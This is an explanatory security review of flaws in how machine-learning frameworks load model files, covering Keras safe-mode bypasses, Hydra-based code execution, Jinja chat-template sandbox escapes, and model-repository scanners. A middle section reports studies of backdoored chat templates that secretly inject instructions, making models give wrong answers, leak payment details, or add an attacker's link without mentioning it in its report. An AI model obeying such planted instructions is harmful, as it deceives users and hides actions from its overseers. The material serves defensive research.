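One of them, `keras.utils.get_file`, downloads files, typically training data. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-8747, explains that a model file could set both the download address and the destination folder. Downloading a file doesn't run it, but an attacker who can overwrite the list of keys accepted for remote login can then log in, if the computer allows remote logins. The advisory therefore reasonably claims code execution "in many cases".

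JFrog published this bypass on 12 March 2025, eight days after the release of 3.9. The CVE record followed in August.

CVE-2025-9906 involves a Keras function that turns safe mode off for the rest of the program, meant for developers who trust their files. The function passed the new check because it belongs to Keras. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes how a file could call this function first and then include a Lambda layer with bytecode. Safe mode would already be off when the loader reached that layer.

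Version 3.11.0 fixed both flaws. According to Digregorio and colleagues, whose report led to CVE-2025-9906, anything the loader takes from a module must now be a `KerasSaveable`, the type Keras uses for layers and other objects it can save. The developers also blocked several utility functions by name. According to GitLab, the loader now applies safe mode before it reads the configuration and doesn't let the file change that setting. The type requirement is the strongest of these changes because it works like an allowlist.

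### Approved classes with dangerous settings

After these repairs, a file could name only Keras's own building blocks, but it still supplied their settings. Three of the approved classes did something risky with theirs:

| Class | Normal purpose | Setting taken from the file | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TorchModuleWrapper` | Uses a PyTorch model as a Keras layer | A PyTorch object, stored as text | Code execution during loading |
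| `StringLookup` | Converts strings to integers with a vocabulary | The vocabulary's location, on disk or online | Keras reads a local file or contacts a server |
| `TFSMLayer` | Uses a saved TensorFlow model as a layer | The path of that model | Attacker's code runs when the model makes a prediction |

The first case is the clearest example of what a list of approved classes fails to prevent. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) reports that `TorchModuleWrapper` decoded a JSON string and passed the result to PyTorch's loader with `weights_only=False`. PyTorch then treated the result as an ordinary pickle, so an attacker could put code inside the string. The flaw affected versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, and Keras fixed it in August 2025, two weeks after HiddenLayer's report. HiddenLayer scores its severity at 9.8, which treats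 the attack as needing no user action, although someone must load the file.

The same class appeared in another advisory in July 2026. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) concerns programs that build the layer directly from a configuration, outside the normal loading function and so without safe mode. Its description lists 3.15.0 as affected, but its version list gives it as fixed, along with 3.12.3 for the older series, so someone who reads only the description might avoid a version that contains the fix.

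*CVE-2025-12058* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in how Keras handles the vocabulary of `StringLookup`, a small tokenizer. The configuration can give a path to a separate vocabulary file, which is useful when the vocabulary is large. But if a stranger wrote the configuration, the loader opens a file of the stranger's choice on the victim's computer. If the path is a network address, the victim's computer sends a request to it, possibly to an internal server that outsiders can't reach.

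GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) covers `TFSMLayer` and lists version 3.13.0. The attacker's code runs when someone uses the model, so a test that only loads the file wouldn't reveal the attack.

An allowlist reduces the code developers have to examine from every installed package to a few hundred classes, but they still have to check what each class does with every setting.

### When safe mode is neither on nor off

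Digregorio and colleagues also loaded files in the old HDF5 format with `safe_mode=True`. Keras accepted the argument but never passed it to the older loading code, so bytecode in a Lambda layer ran without a warning. Transformers' LightGlue also lost the user's choice between two calls. Google's security team first marked the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but the Keras developers then fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by applying safe mode to HDF5 files too (CVE-2025-9905).

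A year later, the original protection against bytecode failed in a different way. The function that rebuilds a Lambda layer takes its own `safe_mode` argument. If the caller doesn't set it, the function uses the setting of the surrounding code, which may also be unset. Version 3.14 treated "not set" as "off", a flaw recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026). The lines of source code that Corgea, a security company, prints from the old and new versions give these results for a Lambda layer with bytecode:

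| Function's own argument | Surrounding setting | Version 3.14.1 | Version 3.15.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Any | Refuses | Refuses |
| Not set | On | Refuses | Refuses |
| Not set | Not set | Rebuilds the function | Refuses |
| Not set | Off | Rebuilds the function | Rebuilds the function |
| Off | Not set or off | Rebuilds the function | Rebuilds the function |
| Off | On | Refuses | Rebuilds the function |

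The third row shows the vulnerability. The last row changed in the opposite direction, because an explicit "off" from the caller now overrides the surrounding setting. That is defensible, since the caller chose it, but a program that relied on the surrounding setting to override an "off" in its own code has lost some protection.

The normal loading function sets safe mode, so the flaw mainly affects programs that copy a model or rebuild individual layers. Developers of conversion and inspection tools often write such programs, and they are also the most likely to handle files from strangers.

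By November 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* listed 11 distinct Keras advisories for the year. Three concern code that runs because of a layer's settings. The others concern files that Keras reads or writes in the wrong place, or files that make it run out of memory.

Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary, and that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". This is a sensible rule for users, but developers can make loading models safer than it implies. Digregorio and colleagues point to ONNX, which describes a model with a limited set of operations. Its files can still trigger bugs in those operations, but code execution is much less likely. However, ONNX can't represent every model and is poorly suited to further training.

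The name of the setting also matters. Digregorio and colleagues showed two pieces of Keras code, differing only in `safe_mode`, to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 worried about code execution with the setting off, and 8 did with it on. The sample was small and not random, but the same people answered both questions, so differences between participants can't easily explain the result.

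### Three libraries and one function

Keras has its own code for turning names into objects. Many other projects use Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta. Its `instantiate` function looks up the object named in the `_target_` field and calls it with the arguments in the configuration. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that three libraries passed unchecked configurations from downloaded models to this function.

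NVIDIA's NeMo is a framework for building speech, language and other AI models. A `.nemo` file is an archive containing a YAML settings file and a weights file. NeMo passed the settings to `instantiate` before it created the model, so a call hidden there ran even if the rest of the file was useless. The weights in the same archive were better protected, because PyTorch by then restricted what a pickle could do. Unit 42 thinks the flaw had existed since at least 2020, and counted more than 700 models in this format on the Hub.

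Salesforce's Uni2TS, a forecasting library, keeps its weights in safetensors files and its settings in `config.json`. It loads both through a Hugging Face library that lets developers register a function to decode particular settings. Uni2TS registered a function for one setting, and that function called `instantiate`.

In FlexTok, an image tokenizer by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, the configuration could even come from inside the safetensors file. The format allows a block of descriptive text, which FlexTok read with `ast.literal_eval`, a Python function that accepts only plain values such as numbers and lists. Hostile text can make this function crash or use too much memory, but can't make it run code. FlexTok then passed the result to `instantiate`, which could run code.

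In all three libraries, the developers seem to have overlooked that `instantiate` accepts functions as well as classes. Its name suggests that it only creates objects, and its own developers' examples use it that way. The libraries would have needed an allowlist even if `instantiate` had accepted only classes, because creating an object also runs code.

Unit 42 had found no malicious files that exploited these flaws as of December 2025. It also identified more than 100 Python libraries used by models on the Hub, of which almost 50 use Hydra. Those that use Hydra are not necessarily vulnerable, because their developers may load only configuration files written in-house or may use Hydra functions other than `instantiate`.

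### One function with many names

After the reports, Hydra's developers added a warning to the documentation and a blocklist of dangerous functions. Hydra compares the text in `_target_` with the names on the list before it imports anything. This check is weak because a Python function can have more than one name.

If a module called `shapes` imports `math`, Python makes `math` available as part of `shapes`, so `shapes.math.sqrt` is another name for `math.sqrt`. Any module that imports `shapes` adds a third name. A blocklist would have to contain every such path through every installed package, and it would become outdated as soon as someone installed another package.

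Checking only whether the name begins with an approved package is also not enough, because `shapes.math.sqrt` passes if `shapes` is approved. The loader can avoid both problems by looking up the name first and then checking where the resulting object was defined. The following table assumes that `math.sqrt` is forbidden and only `shapes` is approved.

| Name in the file | Blocklist of exact names | Allowlist of first parts | Check of the object itself |
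|---|---|---|---|
| `shapes.Circle` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `math.sqrt` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `shapes.math.sqrt` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| `statistics.mean` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The last row stands for everything Hydra's developers didn't think to block. According to Hydra's documentation, the blocklist is incomplete and users shouldn't rely on it alone. As of January 2026, no released version of Hydra included the list.

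NVIDIA combined the two stronger checks in NeMo 2.3.2, which fixes CVE-2025-23304. NeMo first compares the beginning of each name with a list of approved packages, then looks up the object and checks its class and the module it really comes from. The first check is still useful because looking up a name imports its module, which can run code. NeMo also searches the whole configuration for names, because a harmless class could otherwise receive the result of a dangerous call as an argument.

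Salesforce fixed its flaw, CVE-2026-22584, on 31 July 2025 with an allowlist of modules and strict checking. The FlexTok researchers updated their code in June 2025 with an allowlist of classes and switched to YAML for parsing configurations. Keras had dropped YAML four years earlier, but YAML is about as safe as JSON if the program uses a safe parsing function.

These repairs have the same limit as the one in Keras 3.11.0. They check where an object comes from but not what it does with its arguments, and NeMo's list includes PyTorch and related libraries, which contain a great deal of code. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described another flaw in how NeMo reads saved models, which NVIDIA has fixed. The advisory's description doesn't mention Hydra.

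A check can also fail because the loader examines one name and calls another. Skops, a library for sharing models made with the Python library scikit-learn, lists the unfamiliar types in a file and loads it only if the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues found that, for one kind of record, Skops checked the module and function names together but then always took the function from Python's `operator` module, whatever module the record named. A user could therefore approve a harmless-looking name and get a different function. Version 0.12.0 rejects such a record unless it names `operator` as the module (CVE-2025-54412).

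### Text run as Python during conversion

Research groups often publish a model in the format of the program they trained it with. Transformers includes scripts that convert these models into its own format. In two of the scripts, the function `convert_config` runs text supplied from outside as Python code. An attacker who controls the text doesn't have to find a suitable function or get its name past a check.

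The scripts belong to two speech models, SEW and HuBERT. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative published both flaws on the same day, in *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025; ZDI-25-1147) and *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025; ZDI-25-1146).

In both cases the victim has to convert a malicious checkpoint. Loading a SEW or HuBERT package already in Hugging Face's format doesn't run the conversion scripts. The likely victims are developers who bring research models into Transformers, and services that convert models automatically for their users.

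There is no public record of a fix. Zero Day Initiative submitted the reports to an outside bounty programme on 14 October 2025. The vendor rejected them on 12 November, and the advisories published on 18 December offered no mitigation except restricting use of the product. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025), the entry for SEW, still listed no fixed version when it was last modified in August 2026. It lists only Transformers 4.57.0 as affected, which is probably the version the researchers tested, so other versions aren't necessarily safe. Hugging Face may have changed the scripts without updating the record, but users can't assume so.

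The advisories don't explain the rejection. One possible reason is that older checkpoints are often pickle files, so a victim who converts one may already have run the attacker's code. This argument fails if the victim has restricted pickle loading and reasonably expects the conversion to be safe.

The SEW flaw scores 7.8, the same score Hugging Face gave CVE-2026-4372, which needed only an ordinary loading call. CVSS accounts for whether a user has to do something, but not for how rarely people do it. The conversion flaws are much less urgent for most users, but a service that converts strangers' checkpoints should run the conversion scripts on an isolated machine without passwords or private data.

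Developers usually fix this kind of bug by parsing the text as data. A function such as `ast.literal_eval` is enough if the text contains only plain values. If it contains calculations, they need a small parser that accepts only those calculations.

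## Chat templates as programs inside the tokenizer configuration

A chat template is meant to be a program, unlike configuration data that acts as one by accident because the loader calls any function the file names. The template comes with the package, and the loader normally runs it every time someone sends the model a message.

Most templates use Jinja, a language that Python developers know mainly from building web pages. In this short example, BEGIN and END stand for the special tokens of an invented model:

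```
{% for m in messages %}BEGIN {{ m.role }} {{ m.content }} END {% endfor %}BEGIN assistant
```

The application supplies a list of messages, each with a role and a text:

```
[{"role": "system", "content": "Be brief."}, {"role": "user", "content": "Name a river in Peru."}]
```

The template goes through the list and produces a single string, which the tokenizer then processes:

```
BEGIN system Be brief. END BEGIN user Name a river in Peru. END BEGIN assistant
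```

The system message normally contains the operator's instructions, which models learn to prioritize over the user's. The last two words mark the start of the model's turn. Real templates can run to hundreds of lines because they also handle tool calls, images and different reasoning modes.

In a Hugging Face package, the template is either a string in `tokenizer_config.json` or a separate file, usually `chat_template.jinja`. A GGUF file stores it in the metadata under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hub in April 2026, containing only 3,130 distinct templates. Volunteers rather than the original publishers make many of these files, so a template often passes through a third party before it reaches the user.

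### From a string to Python's internals

A website's own developers usually write its Jinja templates, so an ordinary Jinja environment (the object that compiles and runs templates) isn't designed to run hostile templates safely. It translates the template into Python code, and a dot in the template, as in `m.role`, can read almost any attribute of a Python object.

This lets a template run commands. Every Python value links to its class, classes link to related classes, and a function links to its module's global variables. A template can follow these links from a plain string to a module that runs commands, and call a function there. The package doesn't need to contain any Python files, which are what `trust_remote_code` is meant to control.

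Jinja also has a sandboxed environment, which checks attributes and calls while the template runs. It blocks some internal attributes and any whose names begin with an underscore, as most of these links do. Transformers uses a stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, which also stops a template from changing the lists and dictionaries passed to it.

| What a template tries to do | Ordinary environment | Sandbox | Immutable sandbox |
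|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text of a message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Follow links to Python's internals | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Delete a message from the list | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Run for hours | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### The same mistake in two libraries

llama-cpp-python lets Python programs use llama.cpp. It ran templates from GGUF files in an ordinary Jinja environment, a flaw recorded as CVE-2024-34359. The code in OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) shows what happened if the calling program hadn't chosen a chat format itself:

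1. The library looked for a template in the file's metadata.
2. It tried to match the metadata to a format it knew. If it found one, it used its own code for that format.
3. Otherwise, it compiled the template from the file.
4. It ran the template when the program sent the first chat request.

The library therefore ran only the templates it didn't recognise, which would include an attacker's. Loading the file without sending a message would have shown nothing unusual. The advisory demonstrates code execution with a harmless command, which is much stronger evidence than the crash reports for llama.cpp's GGUF reader.

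The flaw affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. Version 0.2.72, released in May 2024, switched to the immutable sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail* also gives the missing sandbox as the cause.

Almost two years later, the same mistake turned up in the serving engine SGLang. Its reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query, ran templates with its own function, which created an ordinary environment. Security researcher Stuart Beck discovered the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026), and CERT/CC published it on 20 April 2026 as CVE-2026-5760. An attacker's template had to contain a phrase that made SGLang use this function. Any request to the endpoint then ran the attacker's code.

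Secualive's *SGLangにおける複数の脆弱性* (2026), a copy of an entry in Japan's vulnerability database, gives 0.5.11 as the fixed version of SGLang. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated page from a security company, the developers accepted the fix on 29 April. The fix replaces the ordinary environment with the immutable sandbox, as CERT/CC had recommended. CERT/CC got no response from SGLang's maintainers, and its note, last updated on 27 April, is out of date because it still lists no patch.

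INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) lists a score of 9.8, which again does not reflect that someone has to load the model, unlike the llama-cpp-python flaw's score of 9.6.

The attacker's code is already in the template, so an employee's ordinary reranking request can run it even on a server that outsiders can't reach. Wiz suggests restricting access to the endpoint as a workaround, but this doesn't help if legitimate users still need the endpoint. CERT/CC considers servers open to untrusted networks most at risk.

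SGLang's developers could have avoided the flaw by using one shared, sandboxed function for all templates. When each part of a program creates its own Jinja environment, developers have to remember to sandbox each one, just as vLLM's developers had to remember to add a consent check to every caller.

### Holes in the sandbox

The sandbox has had vulnerabilities too. Python strings have a `format` method that replaces placeholders with values, and a placeholder can also read a value's attributes. The sandbox therefore has to intercept calls to `format` and check the placeholders. Two flaws let a template get around this check:

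| CVE | What the sandbox missed | Needs a custom filter | Fixed in Jinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-56326 | A template could hand the `format` method to a filter, which then called it | Yes | 3.1.5 |
| CVE-2025-27516 | The built-in `attr` filter returned the method without the usual check | No | 3.1.6 |

A filter is a function that a template applies to a value, for example to convert it to JSON. No built-in Jinja filter calls a method passed to it in this way, so the first flaw mattered only if an application had added a filter that did. The second flaw was more serious for loaders because the `attr` filter is built into Jinja. The fix made `attr` use the sandbox's normal attribute lookup.

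Jinja is a separate Python package, so updating the loader doesn't necessarily update the sandbox. Someone who installed llama-cpp-python 0.2.72 in May 2024 and changed nothing afterwards would have the repaired loader but a sandbox with two known holes. A loader can prevent this by refusing to run with a Jinja version older than 3.1.6. Its developers also need to examine any filters or functions they expose to templates, since these run outside the sandbox's checks.

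### When clients send the template

Jinja's sandbox limits what a template can access but not how long it runs. It caps each range at 100,000 numbers, but a loop of that length nested inside another runs 10 billion steps, which take Python at least several minutes.

Publishers gain little from a template that makes their model hang, because operators will soon stop using the model. In vLLM, however, clients could send a template with their request. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026), an entry for CVE-2025-61620, describes two ways to do this, through the `chat_template` parameter or inside `chat_template_kwargs`, a dictionary of additional arguments. Either way, a template that used too much processor time or memory could make the server unresponsive for everyone.

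GCVE's *GHSA-6fvq-23cw-5628*, a copy of GitHub's advisory data, lists vLLM versions as affected from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0. vLLM now rejects templates from clients unless the operator has explicitly allowed them. It has to check both parameters because a client could otherwise send a template through the unchecked one.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates the flaw as moderate because an attacker needs a login or some other way to supply templates. That rating is reasonable for a company's internal server, but on a public service anyone who opens an account may have the necessary access.

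Clients could also disrupt a server without sending a template. In CVE-2025-62426, vLLM passed the entries of `chat_template_kwargs` to one of its own functions before checking which of them the template used. An entry could therefore override one of the function's internal settings and make the server tokenize a long text while it couldn't handle other requests. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) reports that this could delay all other requests for long periods.

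OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) includes two suggested repairs. vLLM could hard-code the internal setting to False, or keep the client's dictionary separate until it has checked the entries against the template. The second is better because it also protects settings that developers add later. Transformers had a similar flaw in how it handled the keys in `config.json`.

### A template interpreter in C++

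llama.cpp doesn't need Python to run a Jinja template, because it has its own interpreter in C++. A template there can use strings, numbers, lists, dictionaries and the functions that llama.cpp's developers have provided. It has no Python objects to explore, so the attacks on llama-cpp-python and SGLang don't work.

However, the interpreter is another C++ program that parses untrusted files. A deeply nested expression could exhaust the stack if the interpreter handles nesting by recursion, and a loop that keeps extending a string could exhaust memory. The interpreter could also have memory errors like those in llama.cpp's GGUF reader.

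This interpreter appears to have no CVE record for a memory error. Known defects have affected the surrounding code, including the buffer calculation that interfered with demonstrating CVE-2025-52566 and the use-after-free errors that ngxson found while adding the sleep option. The lack of a CVE is weak evidence of safety because this specialised program has been used much less than Jinja itself.

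The interpreter also has to copy Jinja's behaviour closely, including the Python string methods that many templates use. Even a difference in whitespace changes the prompt and can make the model's answers worse. Checking a template with Python's Jinja therefore doesn't guarantee that llama.cpp will produce the same prompt.

### Hidden instructions

A template can also attack the user without breaking any of Jinja's rules, because its normal job is to write text into the prompt. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of GGUF models. These lines searched the user's latest message for an ordinary phrase and, if it was there, put an instruction at the start of the prompt, ahead of the operator's system message. In the example about Peru, an order to name the wrong river would come before "Be brief.", and the user would see only the question and the answer.

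The team tested 18 models from seven families, all from 2025 or earlier, with 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the phrase. The hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers.

| Model | Correct with the original template, no phrase | Correct with the altered template and the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
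| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Many of the errors were hard to spot. One model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

The altered template is designed to produce exactly the same prompt as the original unless the phrase appears, so the model otherwise behaves normally. This makes the attack difficult to find by testing. An operator could ask thousands of questions and see nothing wrong if none contained the phrase.

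Another hidden instruction told the models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. They did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in an HTML comment and 67% when it was encoded. The abstract's figure of more than 80% leaves out the encoded version. The researchers repeated the tests on three models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Results in the other engines differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average, as expected, since all four build the prompt from the same template.

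Fogel and colleagues argue that models become easier to exploit as they get better at following instructions. The larger Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models gave fewer correct answers under attack than the smaller ones. But the two Qwen3 models, which were newer than most of the others, resisted better than nearly all of them, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a cause.

### Agents with an altered template

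The same method can make an agent carry out an attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral 8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS 20B and 19.2% with Qwen3 8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3's low rate to its long reasoning, during which it often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens. They don't consider this a safety feature, and a higher token limit might make the attack succeed more often.

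In a second set of tests, Agent Security Bench, the template contained an instruction to prefer a malicious tool. Mistral 8B chose that tool in 83.0% of cases and GPT-OSS 20B in 33.5%. GPT-OSS 20B also chose it in 17.2% of cases without any attack, so the template accounts for only about half of its 33.5%.

According to the abstract, the attack bypassed every defence tested. A warning to ignore injected instructions reduced Mistral's figure to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. Two other defences, which mark off or surround untrusted text, made little difference. These defences target hostile text in web pages, emails and tool descriptions, but the template puts its instruction in the system message, where the model normally receives its instructions.

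The team also tested two real agent programs with altered models. A shopping agent sent test payment details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase as usual. A coding agent added a link to an attacker's script to a web application and didn't mention the link in its report. These trials are few, but they show that a changed template can harm people who never use the model, such as visitors to a website it helped to build.

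### An instruction in every prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, used a simpler design. Their template always adds the same instruction, which tells the model to give a certain label to any text that contains a trigger word. The model therefore has to notice the word itself. They tested six open models on sorting texts into categories. These are the success rates for four of them:

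| Task | No attack | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek 7B | Mistral Small | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 categories | 50% | 99.6% | 95.3% | 100% | 47.0% |
| Spam, 2 categories | 50% | 100% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 64.8% |
| News, 4 categories | 25% | 100% | 72.0% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| Products, 6 categories | 16.7% | 35.6% | 78.8% | 16.6% | 30.7% |

The test texts were spread evenly over the categories, including the attacker's, so a perfectly accurate model would give the attacker's label to half of the film reviews without any attack. Phi-3.5's 47.0% is therefore not evidence that the attack worked, and neither is Mistral Small's 16.6% for products.

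An instruction in every prompt can also affect normal work. On texts without the trigger word, Mistral Small's accuracy at detecting spam fell from 77% to 52%, which is about as good as guessing. The loss was small for most other models and tasks. An operator who records complete prompts could also find this instruction in the first one, whereas Fogel's instruction appears only after the right phrase.

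Wang and colleagues report success rates of 91% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, but they put the instruction in the system prompt because they couldn't change these models' templates. The results therefore show how well the models follow a system prompt, not whether anyone could attack them through a template.

An attacker who can't change the template can sometimes imitate it. *ChatInject* (2025) placed the markers that a template uses to separate messages inside hostile text in a tool's output, so that part of the output looked like a new message. On one test set, imitating the target model's own template raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 57.2% against GLM-4.5 and from 15.6% to 67.3% against Kimi K2, but only from 16.4% to 16.6% against Grok 2. Checking the template file wouldn't reveal this attack, because the file is unchanged. Ding and colleagues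 exploited the same weakness with typed image markers.

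## What scanners and fuzzers find

A scanner searches repositories for malicious files, usually without loading them, while a fuzzer searches for defects in the programs that read model files. Neither can replace the other, because a badly written loader may still crash on a package that passed a scan, and fuzzing a loader, even for years, will not stop it from running a malicious chat template.

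### ConfigScan

Most scanners for model packages focus on pickle and other formats that can carry code. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfigScan, which checks configuration files on the Hub for settings that make a program open an unexpected file, contact an unknown website or fetch a different repository.

ConfigScan starts with simple rules that flag keys containing words such as "url" or "file", and values that contain "http" or "root" or begin with a slash. Another rule compares `_name_or_path`, which usually records where a model came from, with the name of the repository. A language model then summarises the code in the package's README file, especially any network connections or access to local files. It uses this summary and the configuration to propose vulnerabilities, which another language model scores. ConfigScan repeats the analysis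 for each proposed vulnerability to filter out mistakes.

The researchers ran only the rules on 150,000 repositories:

| Risk | Repositories flagged | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Opening files | 13,091 | 8.7% |
| Contacting websites | 1,324 | 0.9% |
| Fetching other repositories | 35,761 | 23.8% |

Almost a quarter of all repositories triggered the last rule. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned model's `_name_or_path` often still contains the name of the original model or a folder on the developer's computer.

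Ding, Fu and colleagues then ran the full ConfigScan tool on 1,000 of the repositories its rules had flagged. It reported two, both named RagRetriever, whose configurations referred to unknown repositories. A manual check found no risk in the other 998, so 99.8% of the rules' alarms in this sample were false, while the full tool raised no false alarms.

Even the two hits are weak evidence of real attacks. The paper calls them malicious in one place and a potential risk in another, and doesn't report what the unknown repositories contained. It also mentions that an attacker could combine a malicious configuration with a Transformers document-retrieval file that used pickle. Both repositories share their name with a class in that file, and one belongs to an account named HuggingWorm, so they may be security researchers' demonstrations.

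Nobody measured how many malicious configurations ConfigScan misses. The 1,000 packages that got a further check were all ones the rules had flagged, and at least 99,824 unflagged packages got no such check. If the 1,000 were a random sample of the flagged repositories, of which there were at most 50,176, two hits would suggest about 100 in total. With so few hits, the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 360.

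The rules wouldn't have caught the `config.json` attack in CVE-2026-4372. The key `_attn_implementation_internal` contains neither "url" nor "file", and its value is normally two names separated by a slash. The attacker could also fill in `_name_or_path` correctly. A language model might have flagged the unusual key as suspicious, but the experiment gave it only packages that the rules had already flagged.

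The rules are no better at finding an edited vocabulary. In many `tokenizer.json` files, the vocabulary's keys are token strings and its values are numbers. A rule that checks only keys would flag nearly every large English vocabulary, because "file" and "url" are ordinary tokens, while one that checks only values would flag none of them. Neither rule's result would change if someone swapped the IDs of "deny" and "allow".

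### Python code on five hosting sites

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) looked for packages with Python code that can run during loading. The researchers selected repositories by a custom-code tag or by typical file names, except on OpenMMLab, where they included every repository.

| Site | Repositories | With custom code | Share |
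|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

These repositories contained 128,487 Python files. By following function calls and imports from the files that a loader opens first, the researchers narrowed them down to 67,009 that could run during loading. They checked these with four tools. The results for Hugging Face were:

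| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky Python patterns | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Risky patterns in many languages | 1,691 (4.6%) | NumPy functions in PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | Unsafe flows of data | 1,894 (5.2%) | Possible timing attacks (98%) |
| YARA | Byte patterns, including those of malware | 2,562 (7.0%) | A file format for 3D models (83%) |

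Most of these findings, such as `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false, and a 3D file format, aren't signs of an attack. The study's more worrying findings on Hugging Face include 1,557 reports of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 of `eval`, a function that runs text as Python. Even these are common in legitimate research code, and the study doesn't confirm that any repository was malicious.

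The tools' results also differ widely. On OpenCSG, Bandit flagged 32% of the repositories with custom code, while YARA flagged only 0.4%. The proportion of packages reported as "suspicious" therefore depends mainly on the tool's criteria.

Siddiq and colleagues also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading. That result is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mainly examine saved model files rather than Python source code. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five sites with documented automatic scanning. None of the sites isolated custom code while it ran.

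The study deliberately excludes repositories without custom code, which make up about 98% of those on Hugging Face. A package that exploits CVE-2026-4372 could be among them, because it needs only an edited `config.json` and no Python files of its own.

### Few malicious files, many alarms

An earlier study, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), describes a scanner called MalHug that ran on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. In a little over three months, the scanner monitored about 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. It also found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets.

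At that rate, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. One that caught all 91 malicious models and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 7,049 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Someone has to check the alarms, or users will learn to ignore them.

MalHug and Düzgün's scan of November 2026 looked for different things, so the much lower count in Düzgün's scan doesn't show that attacks have become rarer. MalHug looked mainly for code in pickle and similar formats.

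Whether a file format is safe from code injection depends partly on the programs that read it. Zhao, Hou and colleagues rated GGUF and JSON as safe, and they were right that neither format by itself makes a program run code. But llama-cpp-python had already needed a fix in May 2024 because it ran code from chat templates in GGUF files.

### Fuzzing a vocabulary loader

To fuzz llama.cpp's GGUF reader and the code that builds a vocabulary from its output, a programmer writes a fuzz target, a short program that passes a file to the loader. The compiler adds instructions that record which branches of the code run. A coverage-guided fuzzer then repeats these steps:

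1. It picks a file from its corpus, a collection of sample inputs that may start with a few small, valid models.
2. It changes the file, for example by flipping a bit or replacing a count with a very large number.
3. It loads the file and records the branches that ran.
4. If the file reached a new branch, it adds the file to the corpus.

Step 4 makes the search much faster than guessing. Random bytes match the four-byte signature of a GGUF file once in 4,294,967,296 attempts on average. If a program checks the four bytes in separate branches, the fuzzer can keep each correct byte and work on the next. This takes an average of 256 attempts per byte, or about 1,024 in total, counting only attempts that change the right byte. A valid starting file already contains the signature, so the fuzzer doesn't have to find it. LLVM, the compiler project behind the fuzzer libFuzzer, recommends starting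 with a set of samples.

Fuzzing also requires a way to detect errors. When llama.cpp reads one-byte scores as four-byte numbers, for example, a normal build may keep running, but a build with AddressSanitizer stops and reports the line of code. Other sanitizers detect the use of uninitialised memory or operations that C++ leaves undefined. C++ allows unsigned integers to wrap round, so the usual sanitizer settings don't report an unsigned overflow in a size calculation, only the out-of-bounds access that may follow.

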